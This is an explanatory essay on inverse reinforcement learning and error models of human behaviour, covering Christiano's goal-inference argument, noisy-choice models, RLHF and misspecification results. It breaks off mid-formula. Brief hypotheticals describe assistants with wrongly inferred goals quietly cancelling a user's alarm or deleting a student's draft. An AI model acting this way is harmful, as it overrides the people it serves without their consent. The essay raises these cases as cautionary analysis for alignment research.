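# Can human imperfections be modelled as departures from a rational agent with fixed goals?

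## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. With these methods, someone who wants a machine to act on a person's behalf does not have to write down in advance, as a formula, everything the machine should aim for. The methods work best when people pursue their goals more or less sensibly. People often do not, so a program that infers goals from behaviour also needs an account of how people go wrong, and it is disputed whether anyone can supply one.

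A policy describes what an agent does in every situation, giving a probability for each action where behaviour varies. A reward function expresses a goal numerically by giving each action in each situation a score. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses chess as an example with an obvious reward function: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

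Most actions pay off later, so an agent has to add up scores over time. The usual total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the score now, r₁ the score one step later, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant scores count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding it by trial and error, and it needs the reward function at the start.

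Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. In the procedure outlined in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an engineer takes a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of situations and actions, and adjusts the parameters of a reward function until it explains the demonstrations as well as possible. The engineer can then train a new policy that is optimal for that reward function and use it in situations that no demonstration covered. Economists do something similar with consumers. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their purchases and trades, then computed what the same people would do under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

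The first algorithms to carry the name came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They set the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The second adjective carries a lot of weight. If every action is the best available one for the agent's goal, then every action is good evidence about the goal. (Even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell already knew.)

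Suppose a woman sets an alarm for six so that she can go running, but at six she switches it off and goes back to sleep. The natural readings treat one of the two acts as a slip. She may want to run, in which case switching off the alarm was a lapse, or she may want the sleep, in which case setting it was wishful thinking. A reward function could make both acts optimal, perhaps by assuming that she enjoys setting alarms, but few people would accept it as a description of what she wants. If one act was a slip, which one shows her goal? And who decides that, the woman in the evening, the woman at six, the programmer of her digital assistant, or somebody else?

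Here, a mistake means an act that does worse than an available alternative by some stated standard. Whether an act is a mistake therefore depends on the standard. Switching off the alarm is a mistake if the standard is fitness, but it may not be one if the standard is rest.

A subagent is a process within a person that we can describe as having its own aim and influencing what the person does. We could describe the woman as having one subagent that plans runs and another that seeks sleep, with each prevailing at a different hour. This description may or may not be more than a figure of speech.

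### Copying people and doing better than they do

A program can learn a good deal from people's behaviour without a model of their mistakes. In imitation learning, it is trained on records of situations and the action a person took in each, and learns to produce the same actions. Rawat and Rust note that this requires no assumption that the actions were optimal. A program that imitated the woman would set the alarm in the evening and switch it off at six. Its designers would count both actions as correct because they would judge the program only by how accurately it copied her, and they would never have to decide which action was the slip.

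An accurate model of a person must include their mistakes, so predicting what people do differs from doing their task well. Chess makes it possible to measure the difference. In *Maia-2* (2024), Tang, Jiao and colleagues trained a program to predict human players' moves from the position and both players' ratings. Averaged over three bands of skill, it picked the human move 53% of the time. Stockfish, an engine that plays far better than any human, agreed with the human move about 40% of the time at the best setting they tried. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia programs, reports that searching ahead through possible continuations made their predictions of human moves worse, although such search matters a great deal for strong play.

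Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that, at least in a simple setting, a program that imitates people exactly cannot outperform the best of them. Suppose the training data come from k players, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. A program that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of the players' policies. Its expected score is therefore the average of their expected scores, which cannot exceed the best player's.

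There is a way round this result. Zhang and colleagues trained chess programs on games between players rated no higher than a chosen ceiling, then had the programs almost always play the move to which they gave the highest probability, rather than play each move as often as the data suggested. The programs with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, while one with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from. Nobody had marked the good moves for these programs, so the improvement can seem to have needed nothing beyond the game records.

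Always choosing the most common move relies on the theory that common moves show what players are trying to do and rare ones are mistakes. The method works when that theory is true. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a player who chooses at random in a fixed fraction of cases and otherwise finds the best move. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts and got the rest wrong independently of the others. A language model trained on their combined writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote does not correct.

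The alarm example shows how the theory fails for a single person. Suppose the woman sets her alarm every evening, switches it off on four mornings out of five, and goes for a run on the other. A program that always picks her most common action will set the alarm every evening and switch it off every morning. It removes her runs but keeps the conflict between evening and morning, because setting the alarm and switching it off are both common.

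To do better than a person, then, a program must discard part of that person's policy. In IRL, the error model determines which part, by describing how behaviour departs from the best pursuit of the goal. If the error model treats acts in the first minute after waking as unreliable, the program infers that the woman wants to run, and a helpful assistant might make the alarm harder to switch off. If it instead treats plans for the next day as over-optimistic, the program infers that she wants to sleep, and the assistant might quietly cancel the alarm. Both programs are fitted to the same behaviour and could predict it equally well.

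In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), calls the model of human error "the main affair" in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Machine-learning researchers normally assume that a more accurate model is better, but Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to perfect mimicry. IRL can improve on mimicry only through its explicit model of the person's mistakes.

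### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano considered a general plan for keeping AI systems useful and under control. The system would watch what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to those preferences, asking questions along the way. He liked the plan because researchers could start on it at once with real systems and would see each difficulty in a concrete form. But he thought it rested on the optimistic assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that the human is imperfectly pursuing.

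Christiano isolated that assumption by removing every other difficulty. He assumed unlimited computation and access to the person's complete policy, a table showing what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The easy goal inference problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano judged the problem wide open, and thought it would be very tough even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

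More data and faster computers might help a real system, which has a limited record and limited time to study it, but they would not help here. The woman's table already covers even mornings that will never happen, such as those when the alarm is in the kitchen, a friend is waiting at the door, or somebody has offered her fifty pounds to get up, but no entry is marked as a mistake.

Asking her what she wants adds no information, because the table already contains her answers. It may show that at nine in the evening she would say she wants to run, and that at six in the morning she would say she wants to be left alone. A rule that counts only her evening answers would settle the conflict, and it may even be a good rule, but it is an error model that somebody had to choose.

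Even a complete table of what a person would do in every situation might not be enough to infer what she wants. She can have a wish that never affects what she does or says, and the table would not reveal it. Christiano's version of the problem sets such cases aside, which also makes it easier.

### Where simple error models are enough

Christiano grants that the problem has a workable solution in some narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. His example is driving from one place to another.

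Google has since applied IRL to this problem on a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how the company's researchers inferred scores for stretches of road from the routes that travellers took. The road network had some 200 million states, and the features of each stretch included expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Their error model assumed that travellers mostly choose the better route, with some randomness. The recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took on about 50% of trips, up from about 43% with Google's existing method. The researchers put the relative improvement at 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

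The program became better at predicting routes, which is a real success. But the researchers measured agreement with what travellers did, which does not establish that the program can tell a preference for a scenic road from a habit of taking a slow one. In route-finding the difference rarely matters much, because most drivers want to arrive soon and without trouble, and a recommendation that repeats a common habit delays them by a few minutes. The team also removed trips containing loops before the learning began, to improve data quality. This was sensible, and it means that people had already decided which driving should count as evidence.

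Christiano contrasts driving with designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. The last three have consequences well beyond any simple domain. Experts also disagree about what counts as doing them well, so there is no agreed standard for identifying errors. Yet these are the tasks at which people would most want a machine to outperform the best human.

### Why the mistakes may be as hard to model as the person

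Outside narrow domains, Christiano goes further and doubts that a model of human imperfections, meaning the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals, would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He offers this as a judgement, without proof, but a fairly direct argument supports it.

A goal and an error model together have to reproduce what the person does. Suppose the woman has a simple goal, to be fit and reasonably rested. The error model must then account for everything peculiar about her behaviour, including that she gets up if a friend is waiting and stays in bed when it rains, except in the week before a race. An error model that covers all this is about as detailed as a full description of her behaviour, and it must also identify which parts of that behaviour are errors. A program with a narrower domain, such as correcting slips in arithmetic,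 needs no theory of the whole person, because the rules of arithmetic determine what counts as an error.

The error models in use when Christiano wrote were much less detailed than this. Some added random noise to the observations of a person's behaviour. Others used a standard mathematical model in which people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano objects that human decisions come from many interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproduction, and not from a rational agent with some noise added. It is therefore unclear whether there is any good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. If one insisted on a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely one would be something like reproductive success, which hardly anyone wants an assistant to pursue for them.

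Christiano objects that learning the error model from data, instead of writing it by hand, would lack a criterion of success. Training requires a measure of which model is better. A model of behaviour can be judged by whether its predictions are correct, but no such test shows whether a program has correctly separated what people want from the errors they make. Later researchers formalised this worry as a theorem.

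This is also why he did not expect ordinary progress in AI to remove the difficulty. He thought it would probably bring good predictions of human behaviour and machines that match human experts, but he cared about what would still be missing. Enough progress in cognitive science might conceivably supply the missing piece, though he thought cognitive scientists were much more likely to find that the question was not well defined. He prefers to start from how people deliberate rather than look for a hidden goal behind their acts.

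## How a model of mistakes turns behaviour into a goal

Christiano doubted that anyone could write a full model of human error. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have mostly started with a far smaller model, a formula with one adjustable number, and added particular human failings where the formula gave implausible answers. In the small worlds they study, the inferred goals are often sensible and tend to match what people watching the same behaviour infer.

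### The noisy-choice model

The formula assumes that people usually, but not always, take the better option:

P(a) ∝ exp(λQ(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that a person takes action a in a given situation, and Q(a) is the total score, including later scores, that the person can expect after taking it. The exponential function exp turns each value Q(a) into a positive weight. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ is the rationality coefficient. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and as λ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Researchers also call this noisy-choice model Boltzmann rationality, or softmax.

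For a given λ, how much more likely one action is than another depends only on the difference in their values. With λ = 1, an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth 3 more is about 20 times as likely. The more value a mistake loses, therefore, the less likely it is. Doubling every value and halving λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often set λ to 1, which fixes the unit of value.

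The noisy-choice model is an example of a planning rule, a function that turns a reward function into a policy, biases included. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and explains why it uses an exponential. Suppose the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, regardless of which other actions are available. Given three actions, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. Adding differences in value therefore multiplies the ratios, and among increasing functions only an exponential has this property.

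Pitis notes that the starting assumption fails when options resemble one another. If the woman with the alarm values running and sleeping equally, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If her next alarm clock has two buttons that both silence it, the formula counts them as separate actions and gives running a probability of only one third, although her preferences haven't changed.

Developers of chatbots rely on the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their verdicts, and the developers tune a language model to produce answers that score well. The usual way to fit the reward function is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers the first answer with probability

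1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the noisy-choice model with two options. Developers who use it with a fixed λ assume that people's verdicts go wrong at random, and less often when one answer is much better than the other.

### Two error models for one alarm clock

With a planning rule in hand, a program can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

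P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the plausibility of the reward function R before observing the behaviour. P(behaviour | R), which the planning rule gives, is the probability that a person with that goal would have acted as observed. The product of the two, rescaled, is the plausibility of R after observing the behaviour.

Suppose the woman now switches off her alarm on nine mornings out of ten and runs on the other. Two candidate goals start out equally plausible. The first makes her nine times as likely to sleep as to run, and the second makes her nine times as likely to run. Each morning in bed multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by nine, and the single run divides them by nine. After ten mornings the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one.

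The program can also search for the values that fit best. With λ = 1 and no other source of error, odds of nine to one require exp(Q(sleep) − Q(run)) = 9, so sleep is worth about 2.2 (ln 9) more than running.

Now let the error model include a habit. On 85% of mornings the woman acts on autopilot and always switches the alarm off. On the remaining mornings she chooses noisily, and switches it off with probability p. The total must still come to nine mornings in ten:

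0.85 + 0.15p = 0.9

This gives p = 1/3. When she chooses at all, she is twice as likely to run as to sleep, so running is worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more than sleep.

Both models give switching off a probability of 0.9, so they fit her mornings equally well, but they imply opposite goals. The inferred goal depends on the share of mornings that the programmer attributes to autopilot. It is sleep if that share is below 80% and running if it is above, and her mornings alone do not determine the share.

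A defender of the method could fairly reply that two error models that agree when the alarm clock is on the bedside table may disagree in other situations. If moving the clock across the room breaks her habit without changing her goal, the autopilot model predicts that she will run on two mornings out of three, while the pure-noise model still predicts one in ten. Somebody could test this by moving the clock and counting her runs. The more exactly a model describes a failing, the more such differences there are to test, which is a good reason to replace unexplained noise with particular human weaknesses.

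### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a model of two weaknesses, ignorance and inconsistency, to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. It is meant for cases such as a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

One weakness was false belief. The agents in their model assign probabilities to facts they cannot see, such as whether a restaurant is open, revise them after each observation, and plan accordingly. The other was inconsistency over time. An agent divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect, so it may abandon the plan that looked best from a distance when a temptation is close by. A naive agent doesn't expect this, because it assumes that its later self will weigh things as it does now, while a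 sophisticated agent foresees the change and can plan around it.

The agents walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but passes a doughnut shop near the end and goes in. Her route is poor whichever place she prefers, since she never reaches the cafe and the other doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. It makes sense if she is a naive planner who prefers the cafe. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops.

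The program infers a goal by going through a grid of possible agents, each with a reward function, a set of beliefs, a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and a level of noise. It weights each agent by how probable the observed path would be for that agent. From Alice's path, it infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to walk past them. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's detour could also mean that she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed.

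Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They asked 120 participants, who had already seen the agent choose the cafe twice, to rate explanations of one of the two paths. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Another 71 people saw one path without any history and wrote explanations for it. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, although both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above inconsistency over time.

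The last comparison used an agent who chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this agent prefers the cafe. When its hypotheses excluded inconsistency over time, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 human participants, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The stated margin of error was seven points, so an even split remains possible, but a simple count of visits would have favoured doughnuts. All the comparisons tested the program against the opinions of onlookers. Agreement with them can show that the program reasons about others much as people do, but not that either is right. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard among the priorities for later work.

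### Wrong ideas about what one's actions do

The walkers in these streets could be wrong about opening hours, but they knew where each step would take them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who misjudge the effects of their own actions. For example, a driver who skids on an icy bend may have steered well for a dry road.

Reddy and colleagues' method first has a person perform tasks whose reward functions are already known. A program searches for beliefs about the effects of actions under which the person's behaviour would have been nearly optimal. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks. One known task is not enough, because the program can explain anything the person does by supposing that they expect every action to lead straight to the target. With several tasks, one set of beliefs has to explain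 the behaviour in all of them. The method could in principle work without known reward functions, but the researchers found that identifying the correct beliefs then usually became too difficult.

In a simulated grid, IRL failed to recover a misinformed user's reward function when it assumed that the user understood the world correctly. It succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had learned. A rival method for learning beliefs and reward together beat a random policy but did much worse than the two-step method.

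Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their play would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game. To help them, it worked out where the player expected each action to take the craft and substituted the action that would take it there under the game's real physics. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

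Reddy and colleagues took this as support for the inferred beliefs, since nobody can inspect the players' real ones. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever its pilot believes. The study is therefore better evidence that the assistance helped than that the program inferred the players' beliefs correctly.

### Planning a few steps and then getting stuck

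The noisy-choice model describes a person who knows the value of every option but sometimes fails to pick the best. Many ordinary mistakes don't fit this description. Someone who locks herself out of the house, for example, has usually failed to think far enough ahead.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that draws a random budget for thinking, searches for a plan until the budget runs out, carries out the partial plan and then thinks again. The search is somewhat random, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. One test world is a maze with three gems, doors and single-use keys. The agent may use its first key on the nearest door and so be unable to reach the gem it wants.

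A program that models this kind of failure can infer the goal behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the goal at intervals along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human guess. The correlation for Bayesian IRL with noisy choice was 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the paths in advance to help with its calculations. When an agent turned back to fetch a second key, the noisy-choice program kept rating a gem that needed no second key as the likelier goal, because it treated the return as random backtracking. On paths from five human players, the new program ranked the true goal first in 79% of mazes and 73% of word puzzles, given three quarters of the path.

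*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), added two more sources of error. An agent may carry out an action it did not plan, such as dropping a block, and it may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In their word puzzle, an agent who wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer". The 27 participants recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were stacked. The noisy-choice model shifted probability towards "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from "paer". Across all the paths, the full model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the word puzzle.

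However, the simple model did slightly better than the full one on slips of action in the maze, and unexpectedly well on short-sighted plans in the word puzzle, where the agent had to undo only one or two moves. Noise seems to describe small errors fairly well when people soon correct them, but it poorly describes errors that change everything afterwards.

### What has followed since 2025

Recent work has kept this structure but added more weaknesses and richer tasks. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, added inattention. Their simulated drivers plan as if only some of the objects on the road were there. A driver is more likely to consider an object the more doing so improves the plan, after a small deduction for mental effort. Each driver also has a bias towards or against noticing ice, traffic cones and parked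 cars. The researchers specified the goal and used the program to infer the biases.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 trips, so that they could compare the program's estimates with the drivers' true biases. The program estimated a bias towards ignoring parked cars less accurately than a bias towards ignoring cones, which it estimated well, because behaviour gives the least evidence of a bias when the stakes are high enough to override it. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone, but hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, so drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias.

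*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models human participants and lets their depth of planning vary from moment to moment. Its program learns a single reward function and several policies that pursue it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps, then uses a learned estimate for the rest. Another component mixes the policies according to the situation. The program predicted actions in episodes it had not trained on more accurately than a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Its accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and 71.8%, compared with 62.9%, for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

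These gains are in prediction, and the inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so what changed was mostly the account of how people pursue reward. Measures derived from the inferred depth also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety in one task and impulsivity in the other, which is some reason to think that depth describes the players and is more than a device for fitting data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the reward still requires an assumption about how a participant plans.

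Other papers make weaker assumptions about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their program between three and twenty possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a study of robots that learn from a few demonstrations, allows an open-ended range of goals by expressing each one as a short computer program. It still treats the demonstrator as a planner with limited abilities. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what they like. They choose noisily according to their current estimate of their own reward function, and this estimate approaches the true function with experience.

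*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each human comparison of two answers its own λ. A language model judges whether the preferred answer reflects a known bias, such as anchoring on the first figure one hears. If so, λ falls towards zero. The formula then gives each answer a probability near one half whatever its reward, so the comparison has very little effect on what the program learns.

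To test this, Horter and colleagues built a training set from questions with known answers, in which simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before training, 1.8% after the usual training with a fixed λ, and 67.6% after training with the adjustable λ. The gain depended on how well the judge detected each kind of bias. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most for the four it detected little better than chance. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to confuse the biased answer with the sound one.

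### One true goal and a list of distortions

Every model here that infers a goal includes a true goal that stays fixed while behaviour departs from it. Alice values the cafe and the doughnuts as much when she gives in as when she set out, and only the discounting changes. In the word puzzle, "paer" is by definition a temporary corruption of an original goal. Even the person who is still learning what she likes has a fixed reward function to learn. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people hold true preferences which bias may obscure.

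The modeller also writes the list of distortions. A program can estimate how strong each listed distortion is and can often identify which one fits best, as it did with temptation and false belief, but it cannot add a distortion to the list or move one from the list into the goal. Evans and colleagues gave their participants explanations that included the agent wanting variety or a long walk, but their program used only reward functions that gave each restaurant a fixed value, so a taste for variety had to be interpreted as something else.

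Horter and colleagues concede that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is strong for their multiple-choice questions, because logic or probability theory can check the answers to many of them. It is much weaker for an alarm at six in the morning, because whoever wrote the error model supplied the 85%.

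## What happens when the model of mistakes is wrong

If the woman with the alarm is on autopilot on 60% of mornings and a program assumes 85%, the program concludes that she wants to run when she actually wants to sleep. This mismatch between the error model a learner assumes and how the person really chooses is called misspecification. Nobody has a complete theory of human choice, so every learner's model is misspecified to some degree, and the practical question is how much harm this does. Theorists and experimenters have given rather different answers. Much of the difference comes from how many possible goals they let the learner consider.

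### Wrong about options, knowledge or plans

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes how a learner infers false goals when it is wrong about the actions open to a person, the information she has, or her long-term plans.

The simplest mistakes are about which options a person has. Suppose a man takes the stairs every morning although his building has a lift. If a program's model includes the lift as an option, the program will infer that he likes the stairs, with more confidence each day. But if the lift needs a key card that he lacks, his climbing is not evidence that he likes them. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of what he values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand, which the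 video does not record. Using ready-made software to label actions builds in an answer to this question without any evidence for it.

Mistakes about what a person knows are probably more common. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. If a man keeps forgetting his passwords, a program that assumes he remembers them infers that he likes resetting them. Inattention has similar effects. If one of Banerjee and colleagues' inattentive drivers hit a traffic cone, a learner that assumed full attention could infer that she didn't care whether she hit cones.

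Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 each time she does it, and finishing brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, but this person waits until the ninth. One learner modelled her as optimal apart from some noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the task was not worth the trouble to her. When she finished on the last day, it attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of R returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner allowed for the kind of discounting that led Alice to the doughnuts, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the task.

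Adding a bias to the model helps only if it is the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that instead models her as overvaluing immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

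Long-term plans can also lead a program to infer the wrong goal. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that models her plan can do better, but small errors about the details may bring it below 99%, and training that rewards only accurate prediction will then favour the first program, which has her goal wrong.

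One could reply that a program with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as which chapters she studies before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but are wary of relying on it. They give an example from language modelling, where programs that treated text as a simple sequence had predicted words better than programs built on grammatical trees, although linguists expected the reverse. Suitable records are also scarce. A website may log every page of course notes that a student reads, but not the exam she was reading them for.

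### Which mismatches are harmless in theory

In all these cases the learner goes wrong because the person's behaviour, read through the wrong planning rule, fits another goal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this can happen. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy. The person acts by a planning rule g, the learner assumes a rule f, and the learner settles on some reward function that would produce the observed policy under f. The assumed rule is robust to the real one if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

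f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

Here R₂ is the person's real reward function and R₁ is one the learner might infer. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f passes the same test when it is correct, meaning that f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

Two reward functions are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies the same way.

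| Rule the learner assumes | Mismatches that preserve the best policies | Mismatches that preserve the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None (the order can be wrong even if the rule is right) |
| Noisy choice | Any real rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions, and only those, the most likely in every situation | Only a wrong value of the rationality coefficient λ |

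The noisy-choice model meets the weaker standard even when the frequencies of mistakes don't follow the exponential formula, provided that in each situation the person chooses the best action more often than any other. There is no such guarantee if the person is usually wrong in even one situation. The woman on autopilot is an example, since she usually switches the alarm off although running is better by her own goal.

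The learner must also know how heavily the person discounts the future and what effects her actions have. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard planning rules, any error about either can change which policies rank best. They added that a slight error would presumably produce an inferred reward function similar to the true one, but left the matter for later work.

Their later work did not support this. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced equivalence with a distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when both put all policies in the same order. A planning rule is ε-robust if it meets the earlier conditions with "equivalent" changed to "at a distance of at most ε". They found that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, neither the optimal nor the noisy-choice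 rule is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, which they describe as a very large distance. The only requirement on the environment is that actions make some difference to what happens. The same holds for any error about the effects of actions.

Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and we add to some reward function a reward of 990,000 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is worth 990,000 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. The addition has no effect on behaviour, so the learner cannot rule it out. At γ = 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980,000, and each trip through the corridor yields a net gain of 10,000. A machine that planned with this reward function and the lower discount factor might do nothing but walk up and down the corridor.

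A sensible designer would rule out such a reward function. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid the problem, but point out that the set must still include the person's real one. In an extreme case from their first paper, the set includes only reward functions that reward a single kind of event. A wrong discount factor then need not do any harm, because discounting no longer affects which policies are best.

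Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any sort. Suppose the person's real policy is always within some distance δ of the one the learner's planning rule would produce. A planning rule is continuous if a slight change in the reward function changes the policy only slightly, as with noisy choice. Skalse and Abate show that no continuous rule is guaranteed to be ε-robust for any ε below 1, however small δ is. This result assumes that differences between policies are measured in the ordinary way and that the learner considers a wide enough range of reward functions.

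This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the measure of distance between reward functions ignores how strong a preference is. Under noisy choice, someone who very slightly prefers running to sleep will run on perhaps 50.1% of mornings, and someone with the opposite preference on 49.9%. Their policies are almost identical, but their rankings are reversed, so the distance between their reward functions is as large as it can be, even though neither person has much to lose. The result is more worrying for a machine that optimises hard, because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would lead it to keep a person in bed every morning.

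### When a better model does bring a better goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner describes the reward function by a list of numbers θ, whose true values are θ*. It picks the values θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. The error in the reward is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse predictor of the other.

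They begin with bad news. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any ε > 0, there is a possible human policy that diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every θ, makes each recorded action the most likely one, and still gives

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between any two permitted values of θ).

The proof changes the person's behaviour at the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. Hong and colleagues consider this construction artificial and unlikely to match real people.

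With two assumptions they can rule it out. One is that a single θ* fits the data best. The other is that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, as θ varies, by at least some fixed amount c > 0. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where the average is over possible sets of records, and D is the divergence between the person's policy and the model at the true θ*, averaged over the situations she actually meets. If D halves, so does the limit on the error. Roughly, the second assumption requires that raising the reward for chocolate never turns someone who already prefers chocolate towards vanilla. It sounds harmless, yet Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

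They also put limits on D for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ̃, then D is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

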